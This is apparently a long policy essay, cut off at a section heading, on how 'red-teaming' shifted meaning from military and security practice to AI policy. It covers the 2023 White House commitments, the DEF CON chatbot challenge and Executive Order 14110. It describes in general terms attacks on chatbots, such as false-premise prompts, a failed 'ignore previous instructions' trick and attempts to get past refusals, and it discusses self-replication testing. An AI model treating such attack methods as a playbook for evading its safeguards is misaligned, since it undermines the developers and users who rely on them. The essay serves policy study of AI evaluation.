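# Red-teaming and model evaluation in AI policy: how the terms changed meaning

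## What red-teaming and model evaluation mean in technical work

Model evaluation is any systematic assessment of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is one kind of model evaluation, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. Since 2023, both terms have appeared in AI policy, including the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act.

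Engineers were already using "red-teaming" in two senses before the pledges of 2023, so what the policy texts require depends on which sense they use. In the security sense, a red team imitates a particular attacker. In the broad sense, common in AI since about 2022, red-teaming is almost any search for bad outputs from a model, whether or not the testers imitate an attacker.

### From war games to computer networks

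*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian army's tabletop war game of 1812, which had blue pieces for the Prussian side and red pieces for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal term to the 1960s at the latest, when the US military called the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour the "red team". In the Pentagon's Sigma war games on Vietnam, officials played foreign figures they had expertise on, and the red side sometimes had separate teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union.

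A red team of this kind has to react to what the other side does. John Sandoz led one in a US military experiment in 1999 and 2000 on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. He insisted in *Red Teaming* (2001) that a red team is "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary". His example of real adaptation was Kosovo, where Serb forces put out decoys and used their air defences only sporadically. This preserved the defences and kept NATO aircraft too high to bomb accurately.

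Even so, the military term was never entirely precise. Sandoz noted that people commonly used it for any exercise in playing devil's advocate. Two years later the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, deliberately adopted the loose usage. Its *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) applies "red team" to surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and general sources of independent judgment, including advisory boards that act as sounding boards for whoever set them up. The term's military meaning had therefore drifted twenty years before AI companies took it up.

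Computer security people were stricter, or at least some of them tried to be. The National Security Agency (NSA) had run red teams against classified systems since the 1980s, and in a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver it played the attacker in mock cyberattacks. In a paper annexed to Wright's *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Defensive Information Operations* (2001), the agency sorted its work into three services:

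- In a vulnerability assessment, reviewers read an organisation's security policies, plans and procedures. They do not touch the network and need no legal authority.
- In a vulnerability evaluation, technicians examine the network itself and look for "any and all vulnerabilities", whoever might exploit them.
- In red teaming, an opposing force attacks the organisation's systems during an exercise, sometimes without notice. This needed the approval of the Secretary of Defense.

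The same paper quotes a draft Defense Department directive that defined a red team as an "independent, threat-based, and simulated opposition force". "Threat-based" is the important word, because a red team shows what a given enemy could do with the weaknesses that a vulnerability evaluation lists. The NSA admitted that many organisations inside and outside government did not use the terms this way. What AI developers now call red-teaming is mostly closer to the NSA's vulnerability evaluation than to its red-teaming.

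The modern official definition of a red team still involves imitating an attacker. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group with authority to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The EU's rules for testing banks' defences also involve imitating an attacker.

People most often confuse red-teaming in this sense with penetration testing. In NIST's description, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, skilled testers try to break into a system, within limits of time, resources and skill, to find exploitable weaknesses or to measure how well the system resists. Red team exercises go further, according to the NIST text on ATO Pathways' *ca 8.2*, because they examine the whole organisation and its ability to defend itself, and the attackers may use email, telephone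 calls or personal conversation as well as software. At a hospital, for example, a penetration test might produce a list of forty unpatched servers. A red team imitating a ransomware gang might ignore those servers, talk a help-desk employee into resetting a password, and report that nobody noticed the intrusion for nine days.

Red-teaming also differs from an audit, in which an auditor compares what an organisation does with a stated standard and the organisation has a strong incentive to look good. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one will share less about their weak points. The Defense Science Board likewise wrote, in a draft memo for the Secretary of Defense, that red teams "are not an oversight function". This is a problem for anyone who wants to require red-teaming by law, because a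 legal duty to test tends to turn the test into evidence for a regulator.

### How AI developers widened the word

Some organisations had AI red teams years before chatbots became popular. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were an unusual target because testers were looking for harmful text, such as a racial insult or working instructions for a bomb, rather than a way into a locked network. Anyone with a keyboard could try to get a model to produce such text.

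Two projects from 2022 set the pattern for red-teaming language models. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with the company's models and try to get harmful replies, then published the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to use. At DeepMind, Perez and colleagues automated the process. One language model wrote the test questions, another answered them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) flagged the offensive answers.

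Each method limited what it could find. The crowdworkers had limited time and could reach the model only through an ordinary software interface. Feffer and colleagues report that some kept returning to the same topics because harmful replies were easy to get there, so harder topics could go untested. The automated method could test far more prompts than people could write, but developers had trained such classifiers on existing collections of offensive dialogue, so the classifiers recognised only the kinds of offence in those collections. Neither project had to establish who the attacker was or what the attacker wanted, which a security team would do first.

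The broad sense is now the ordinary one among researchers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Twenty described red-teaming as searching the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail, and they judged their work by its coverage, variety and success rate. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, using labels for what was harmful that were fixed in advance. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although a real attacker can keep talking. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence of how academics use the term than of how teams inside the large AI companies use it.

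Majumdar and colleagues seem to make the opposite complaint, that AI developers have narrowed the term. Red-teaming used to mean challenging a whole plan, including the assumptions and the organisation behind it, ideally before anyone built anything. In AI, it has come to mean probing a finished model. I do not think the two descriptions conflict.

AI developers dropped the requirement that red-teaming imitate a particular attacker, so the term now covers many more kinds of test. They also narrowed its scope to the model, leaving out the organisation around it.

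Practitioners had not settled what AI red-teaming means by the end of 2024. That December, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with people from academia, government and companies. Participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that it had no established best practices (CSET, 2025). Some red-teamers dispute the first point, arguing that the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary.

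### Other kinds of test, and one worry

Several other terms need separating from red-teaming, because companies and officials often use them as if they were interchangeable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on the same material. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified task when testers try to get its best performance. Drawing out that performance, for example by giving the model tools, extra computing time or further training, is called elicitation. Safeguard testing checks whether a model's protections, such as its trained refusals and the filters around it, stop people from obtaining what the developer wants to block. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without access to an AI system, then compare how well the two groups do.

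Suppose the worry is that a model will help someone break into a company's computer network. The tests then look like this:

| Test | What the testers do | What a worrying result establishes | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of hacking exercises and count the ones it solves | The model can solve exercises of that kind | Whether it could manage tasks outside the set |
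| Capability evaluation | Remove the refusals, supply hacking tools and have the model attack a realistic copy of a network | The model can carry out that attack under those conditions | Whether better elicitation would have succeeded |
| Safeguard testing | Try to trick the finished product into giving help that the developer means to block | People can get past the protections | Whether more skilled or patient people could |
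| Red-teaming in the security sense | Imitate one kind of attacker, say a criminal gang with stolen accounts and a month to spare, and pursue its goal | That kind of attacker has a workable route | Whether other attackers have one |
| Uplift trial | Have people attack a practice network with or without the model | Access to the model improves these people's results | Whether it would help other people, or help against other networks |
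| Audit | Check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on them | The developer broke its own rules or someone else's | Whether the rules were any good |

When a company announces that it red-teamed a model for cyber risk and found nothing serious, it could be describing either a capability evaluation or a safeguard test. If its staff ran a capability evaluation, the model probably could not do much damage even without its refusals, so a trick for getting past them would matter little. If they ran a safeguard test, the model may be very capable of hacking but have refused to do it during the test. Safety would then depend entirely on the model's protections, which one new trick could defeat.

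CSET found this confusion between red-teaming and capability elicitation. As a partial remedy, it suggested that people testing a model's guardrails also test the version without them. A model that fails to help with a break-in may be refusing or may lack the ability, and only testing the unguarded version shows which.

Testing a model by itself also has limits. How much an attacker gains from a model depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Red-teaming the model can imitate the attacker's skill and methods, as CSET points out, but it provides no information about the network.

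Like "red-teaming", *uplift* has been used in different senses, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

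### Why finding nothing proves little

A tester who gets a model to write a working attack program has shown that the model can produce it and has found at least one way to make it do so. One success is enough to show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is or how much harm it could do.

Testers who find nothing have learned mainly that their own attempts failed. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's protections and testers try 500 prompts at random, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95 per cent. If a million users then try one random prompt each, about 100 will get through.

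Testers do not choose prompts at random, which can help or hurt. Experts go straight to likely weak points. Crowdworkers under time pressure tend to choose easy prompts, as in the Anthropic project, and leave whole subjects untested. Results can also be out of date within a week if the developer changes the model or its filters. CSET therefore treats a red-teaming result as a snapshot under specific conditions, and objects to reading "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

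If skilled red-teamers with good tools spend two months looking for a particular weakness and don't find it, the developer should be more confident that the weakness is absent or hard to reach. How much more confident depends on details such as the testers' skill, tools and time, which the term "red-teaming" does not specify.

### Five questions and a sample exercise

Feffer and colleagues drew up a long bank of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise. Five questions, most of them condensed from that bank, get at the details that matter most for reading a law:

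1. What is tested? It could be a bare model, a particular version of it, or a finished product with filters.
2. Against which threat? A statement of who the adversary is, what they want and what resources they have is a threat model.
3. By whom, and with what access? An external evaluator, meaning a tester who does not work for the developer, may still depend on the developer for money or have too little access to find much.
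4. What counts as failure?
5. What follows from a failure?

A US missile-defence exercise shows how testers can be matched to the threat they represent. In 1992 a panel worried that the designers of US missile defences were overlooking simple countermeasures that a country without advanced technology might build. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation responded with the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, which the Defense Science Board described a decade later. To imitate an unsophisticated opponent, the organisers had about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees test the defence system, with a new group for each mission. The testers used commercial software, standard machine tools and commercial electronics. The organisers deliberately gave them no classified information about the system, since an expert with secret documents would have been a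 poor imitation of the opponent.

The missile defence had a problem if people like those on the red teams could devise a countermeasure that worked. Several teams built devices, some at reduced scale, that were later demonstrated in flight tests. But the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the findings had much effect on the programme, even after more than a dozen missions.

The US Navy handled that part better. Since the early 1970s it has had a red team for the security of its nuclear-armed submarines. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme and answered to a senior official outside the programme's management who had the power to fix what it found. The Japanese navy handled it badly. When its officers played through the plan for Midway in May 1942, the admiral in charge set aside umpires' rulings that went against his own side. Someone asked what the carriers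 would do if an enemy carrier force appeared on their flank, which later happened in the battle. Nobody had a clear answer, and nobody prepared one.

A much weaker test could involve the same 500 attempts as the calculation above. Suppose an AI company asks ten of its employees to spend two days trying to make a new model misbehave through the ordinary chat window, with each person making 25 attempts a day. Nobody has said which attacker they represent or decided in advance what would count as failure, and the company has no duty to act on anything they find.

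The ten employees may well find a real problem, and the company may fix it. But the exercise is red-teaming only in the broad sense, and a clean result would be very little evidence that a determined criminal couldn't misuse the model. A useful question for each of the pledges, orders and statutes that follow is whether a company could run this exercise, change nothing afterwards, and truthfully say that it had complied.

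## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more AI companies joined that September, bringing the total to fifteen (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

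*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's July 2023 text, lists red-teaming first among the companies' commitments. The companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The text does not define red-teaming or set a penalty for breaking the promise. The companies said they intended to keep to it until regulations on much the same issues took effect.

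### Five areas that need different tests

The companies promised a red-teaming "regime" that would give "significant attention" to five areas. These call for quite different work:

- **Biological, chemical and radiological risks.** The worry is that a system could make it easier for someone to build a weapon. An uplift trial would test that directly, and a capability evaluation is a cheaper substitute.
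- **Cyber capabilities.** Testers need to see whether the model can find or exploit software flaws, so this is a capability evaluation too. The text adds that such abilities can help defenders and might be worth keeping, so a model that passes the hacking test has not necessarily failed the safety test.
- **Tool use and control of physical systems.** Testers need the whole system with its tools connected. A chat window won't do.
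- **Self-replication.** Testers would give the model a computer and some credentials and see how far it gets in copying itself. Nobody has to play an attacker, because the worry is about the model's own behaviour.
- **Bias and discrimination.** Bias usually appears as a pattern across many ordinary answers, for example if a model rates the same CV lower under a different name. Finding it takes large matched comparisons. One racist reply to a cunning prompt is poor evidence either way.

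Imitating an attacker would help with only some of the items on this list, so the White House was using "red-teaming" in the broad sense that AI developers had already adopted.

The commitments describe safety and capability evaluations, "including red teaming", as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promised to advance this research. They also acknowledged that weaknesses might remain after "robust red-teaming", and promised bounties or similar rewards for outsiders who reported them.

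Some of the vagueness is excusable because the science was unfinished. In July 2023 nobody had a settled way to test for self-replication, and a detailed protocol might have been wrong within months. But that is no reason to leave out how long testers should have, or who decides that a model has failed.

### Which models the promise covered

The companies promised a detailed red-teaming regime only for "major public releases of new models within scope". In July, that meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The regime therefore covered none of the products people were using when the commitments were announced.

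The commitments give no measure for "overall more powerful," so a model that beat GPT-4 at chemistry but wrote worse prose might or might not count. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, as the list of examples suggests, the clause covers more and more new models as the industry improves. If it means the day of each release, the clause covers only models that beat every rival, and a developer whose models are always second best never has to test them. On either reading, a model that a company uses only internally falls outside the clause because it is not publicly released.

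The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compared each new model with the signing company's own best one. This made sense for the new signatories, because a smaller developer such as Cohere might have gone years without releasing anything stronger than GPT-4, and the July wording would have required little of it. The new wording still left out a cheaper model released alongside a flagship, however many people used it.

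The same revision loosened the promise in two places. Red-teaming now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts, and companies had to address the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification makes sense for an image generator, which has little need for a self-replication test, but it is circular for a general chatbot, because a company finds out whether a model has dangerous biological capabilities by testing for them.

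### Whether a weak test would comply

In the July 2023 text, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming of models within scope, with "independent domain experts". They also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of adversarial testing of a model's fitness for release. Having ten employees test a model in a chat window for two days would not have satisfied these commitments, because the exercise includes no outsiders.

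The company could fix the exercise with little effort, though, by inviting a virologist and a security researcher for an afternoon, giving everyone a list of the five areas, and publishing a page on what they did and found. A critic could still argue about the words "significant", "robust" and "detailed", but would have few other objections.

On the five questions, the text is strongest on who does the testing, although it does not specify how much access outsiders get, who pays them or how long they have. Companies can choose to test either a bare model or a finished system. The five areas name subjects without specifying threat models, so "bio" covers both a teenager with a chatbot and a state weapons programme. The text also does not define what counts as failure.

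The commitments also set no fixed consequence for a bad result. If the virologist got useful help with a pathogen, the company would have to report the results of its adversarial testing, but it had not specifically promised to fix the model or delay the release. The preface describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them but doesn't specify any steps for meeting it.

### How red-teaming became "security testing"

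The fact sheet the White House issued the same day, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does not contain the word "red-teaming". In it, the companies promise "internal and external security testing" of "their AI systems" before release. The word "security" leaves out bias, which the commitment includes, though the fact sheet's next sentence mentions "broader societal effects". The phrase "their AI systems" is much broader than the commitment, which is limited to models beyond the frontier, so anyone who read only the fact sheet would have thought the companies had promised to test everything they released.

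Many reporters and lawyers repeated the fact sheet's phrase, and some added to it. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) of the Associated Press reported "security testing" and noted that the commitments didn't specify who would "audit" the technology, although auditing is a different activity from security testing. Three days later, the privacy advocacy group EPIC described the promise as "pre-deployment AI security testing" in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

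Law firms changed other details. The fact sheet said independent experts would do the testing "in part". Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* left out those two words and said independent experts "will conduct testing". Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described the tests as "significant new security testing", although the commitments did not require the tests to be new. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies were already red-teaming.

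Writers who kept the word "red-teaming" had to explain it, and they used its security sense. WilmerHale called it a "term of art" for simulating attacks or misuse, and SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, described it as simulating the behaviour of bad actors. SSTI's summary described red teams as testing a system without the knowledge of the people who built it. Some military red teams do work this way, but the companies had not promised to, and a developer probably could not run a surprise test on itself.

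Most of these changes made the promise sound stricter than it was. Almost any search for bad outputs would have satisfied the wording the companies agreed to, while the public was reading about simulated attackers and independent experts.

### The DEF CON event

Three weeks after the announcement, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in the Generative Red Team Challenge, a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the models. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

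The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 tasks. Participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number, get a model to make arithmetic errors, or have it invent a mountain range. Other tasks involved stereotypes, defamation and false information about the law. The task most like a break-in was to persuade a model playing a systems administrator to grant extra privileges. None of the tasks concerned weapons, self-replication or control of physical systems, so the event covered the societal part of the White House list and very little of the rest.

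Participants had the most success with ordinary errors. Judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions on faulty arithmetic and 61 per cent on invented geography, according to the organisers' later analysis, reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*. Only 20 per cent of submissions that tried to get a model to excuse human rights violations succeeded. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked much better. When one participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described Qatar's large iron reserves.

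People submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so the 76 per cent is the share of claimed successes that the judges accepted, not the rate at which the models got sums wrong. Over the whole event, people made 6,384 submissions from 17,469 conversations, and the judges accepted 2,702 of those submissions, or 42 per cent (the slides give 45).

The judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure. In a task about treating some groups as worth less than others, one participant got a model to rate doctors as more valuable than people in other professions. Some judges read this as a remark about the usefulness of medicine, but Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought the model had failed. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported the dispute and quoted Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at Cohere, calling red-teaming for language models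 "super poorly defined". Cohere signed the White House commitments the following month.

The event also produced no verdict on any company's product. According to the organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the records did not identify the vendor behind each answer. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied full systems with extra layers of protection.

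While the organisers were still analysing the results, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the event had demonstrated that external red-teaming could be an effective way to identify "novel AI risks". His office had helped to design the tasks. The evidence for "novel" is thin, since bad arithmetic and invented facts were already familiar faults of chatbots. Mislove also wrote that the event fitted the companies' commitment to "external security testing by independent experts", but many of the testers were students and other newcomers, one of them eleven years old, and most of the tasks had little to do with security.

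Mislove's superior, Arati Prabhakar, praised the event as "structured" and "independent" in an interview for *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (Shivaram, 2023). The participants were independent of the companies, but the tasks were less so because Chowdhury's organisation had designed them in what she called an "equal partnership" with the developers, the White House and civil society groups.

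What the event did well was to bring in people whom a company would not normally hire, and to show how readily a chatbot goes along with a user's mistake. That is useful to know, but it is not what a security team would call red-teaming, and some people there said so. In the closing remarks there was a broad discussion of whether the exercise should have that name at all, according to Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*

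National Public Radio used both senses of "red-teaming" in reports thirteen days apart. It was described as attacking software to find its vulnerabilities in the first report, in Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023), and as testing technology for inaccuracies and biases in Shivaram's later one.

### Whether the companies kept the promise

A year after the first signatures, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done to meet their commitments, and six replied. She found more evidence of technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking than of progress on sharing information or reporting to the public. The answers were self-reported, so they covered only what the companies chose to disclose.

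In a more systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

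Companies scored 53 per cent overall on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average score for red-teaming was 35 per cent, and six companies scored zero. The first three rows below make up the red-teaming score, and the last row is part of the separate commitment on public reporting.

| Indicator | What a company had to show publicly | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
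| Internal red-teaming | Its own tests, distinguished from external ones, covering misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 |
| External red-teaming | An organised exercise by outsiders, with an account of what they did; a bug bounty was not enough | 8 |
| Coverage | Red-teaming in all five areas | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Results | Results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for release | 5 |

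A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence; the company may still have done testing. Adobe, for example, had described internal red-teaming of its image generator, but lost the point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Wang and colleagues add that, outside the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. For red-teaming, this is too generous to the companies, because the first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. A company that says nothing about its red-teaming of a model within scope has broken that promise.

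A better defence is that the commitments did not clearly cover every model assessed. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that may not have been "overall more powerful" than GPT-4.

The scores also depend on criteria that the researchers had to write themselves, because the commitments had none. The researchers ask how much red-teaming the White House wanted, which the commitments do not specify. Even careful scorers struggled to apply the list of five areas consistently. Amazon did not receive the point for coverage because there was no evidence that it had tested self-replication or tool use. Anthropic received it, although the accompanying note mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Elsewhere, the study does credit Anthropic with publishing evaluations of autonomous replication. The evidence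 for Anthropic's external red-teaming point includes its participation in the DEF CON event and its work with biosecurity experts.

Neither study can show that the pledge changed what companies did. Several of the high-scoring companies had been red-teaming before July 2023 and might have published just as much without the pledge. The results are stronger evidence about disclosure. Seventeen months after the first announcement, an outsider with time and a detailed rubric could not tell whether most signatories had done the testing they promised.

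### The promise in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made new promises, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some had already signed the White House list, while Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the new signatories. The companies again promised internal and external red-teaming, now aimed at "severe and novel threats". That phrase easily covers weapons and self-replication but is a poor fit for everyday bias, which the White House text had named.

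The law firm Freshfields listed red-teaming among the "current best practices" that the companies agreed to implement, but practitioners were still saying at the end of that year that AI red-teaming had no established best practices. The companies did not say what access testers should have or which attackers they should imitate.

The larger change was that each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if it could not reduce the risks sufficiently, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This was an improvement on the White House text, which had neither a standard for failure nor a consequence for it.

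However, each company was to include the thresholds in its own framework, and it promised to stop only if it found that a model had crossed one. A less thorough test was less likely to find this. A company could still add two outside experts to the ten employees at the chat window, find no sign of a severe threat and release the model.

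## Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments at the White House. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Unlike the commitments, the order defined red-teaming. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government.

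### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 3(d) defines "AI red-teaming" in two sentences. One describes what it is, and the other describes who usually does it and what they look for. Very few tests fall outside it:

- **"A structured testing effort."** Somebody has to plan the testing. A customer who stumbles on a fault is not red-teaming, but a one-page plan would probably be structure enough.
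- **"To find flaws and vulnerabilities."** A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. A flaw needs no attacker, so a chatbot that gets long division wrong has one.
- **"In an AI system."** Elsewhere the order defines this as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. A spam filter counts.
- **"Often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers."** Because of the word "often", a test in public, without the developer's help, counts too.
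- **"Most often" by dedicated teams "that adopt adversarial methods".** This is the only mention of anything adversarial, and "most often" makes it a remark about common practice. A test in which nobody plays an adversary still qualifies.
- **"Such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, "limitations" and risks from misuse.** These are examples of what testers might find. "Limitations" is the broadest, since every model has some and an ordinary maths exam will reveal a few of them.

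The order's definition of red-teaming requires only that someone plan the test and that its purpose be to find faults. A benchmark qualifies if the developer runs it to look for weaknesses, but an audit that only reviews documents does not, because it involves no testing. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought the definition arguably also covered penetration testing, automated scanning and bug bounties, which security professionals treat as separate activities. They called it an "umbrella term" and warned against confusing the different tests when agencies put the order into practice.

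The broad definition of AI red-teaming in section 3(d) fairly describes what AI developers were already doing. But the words "often" and "most often" are a problem in a rule, because a company has to be able to tell whether it has complied.

### Repeatable tests and adaptive ones

Section 2(a) of the order, which sets out its policy on safety, calls for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". A test is repeatable if another team can run it and get nearly the same result, and standardised if it gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions. A fixed set of hacking exercises with a time limit could meet both requirements.

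Red-teaming mostly cannot be run as a fixed, repeatable test. Good red-teamers change their approach as they learn how a model responds, so two teams may both do good work and find quite different faults in the same model. Repeating attacks the developer has already blocked reveals little, and a developer who knows the attacks in advance can train the model to resist them.

A government can reasonably want both red-teaming and standardised evaluation. A red team might discover that a model gives weapons advice when the user poses as a novelist, and a standardised test could then measure how often the trick works on that model and its rivals. The order assigned the two kinds of work separately. Section 4.1 required NIST to start work on benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and a different paragraph required it to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy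 had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The order's reporting requirements for companies, however, referred only to red-teaming.

### A score for a search

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) set out the reporting duty for companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could be highly capable at dangerous tasks. These companies had to report a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing" and describe their safety measures, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests".

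The order's word "performance" suits an exam, with set questions and a marking scheme, better than it suits red-teaming. A red team produces a list of faults, and the length of the list depends on the testers as much as on the model. If five people find three faults in one model and fifty people find thirty in another, those numbers don't show which model is safer. The easiest way to "improve performance" would be to block the exact prompts that the red team used. The model would then do perfectly if the team tried them again, but an attacker could get round the fix by rewording them.

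When the Commerce Department reused the phrase in 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out another difficulty with it. Some tests measure how much a model can help with biological weapons, so better performance would mean a more dangerous model. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

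High performance is the goal in the order's reporting duty, but in Section 3(k) it is a danger: the section defines a dual-use foundation model partly by its "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, but only two after its developer trains it to refuse such requests. The second result looks like a collapse in performance if the test is read as a capability evaluation, and a big improvement if it is read as a safeguard test. The model's underlying ability may be unchanged, so someone who stole it and removed the refusals could still use it for hacking. Section 3(k) accounts for this by counting models as dual-use even if they are provided to users with safeguards. However, the reporting duty doesn't require companies to say whether the safeguards were on during the test.

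Officials made the order sound even more like an examination. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The CyberWire's *Red-teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023), described what companies would report as "safety test results" and promised "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing". Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) attributed the second phrase to the order itself, but the order told NIST to write guidelines to "enable" developers to red-team. According to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2024), the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said in January 2024 that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar", although the order had not set one.

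### Four dangers on the interim list

Companies had to start reporting months before NIST's red-teaming guidelines were due, so until the guidelines existed, the order required companies to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in four areas. The table shows what testers would need to find out in each area and some of the measures METR later recommended to the Commerce Department.

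| Area on the interim list | What testers need to find out | Measures that METR suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Making biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use | Whether people get further with the model than without it | Uplift studies; multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge; attempts to get past the model's refusals |
| Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Whether the model can find flaws and write working attacks | Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges; uplift studies; attempts to get past refusals |
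| Using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" | Whether the model can act effectively when it has tools | Under the heading of autonomy, the length of task that a model can complete |
| Self-replication or propagation | Whether the model can copy itself and keep running | Tasks that measure the abilities needed for self-replication |

In all four areas the main issue is what the model can do, or help someone do, so most of the suitable tests are capability evaluations. Playing an adversary is mainly useful for checking whether the model's refusals hold. METR included that check for biology and hacking as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that testers judge to have worked. But its list also included a survey of how much a company's employees expected AI progress to speed up, which is hardly a test of a model.

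The Commerce Department seems to have read the term the same way. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), that red-teaming efforts "involve testing for dangerous capabilities". That description fits the interim list well but leaves out much of the definition in section 3(d).

The list closely resembles the five areas in the White House commitments, but omits bias, chemical weapons and radiological weapons. The order therefore did not specifically require companies to report results on discriminatory outputs, even though it gave them as an example of what red-teaming finds.

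The phrase "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" required companies to disclose tests but did not require them to run any. A developer that had never tested its model for biological risks had nothing to report on that subject.

### Why a defence law, and which models it reached

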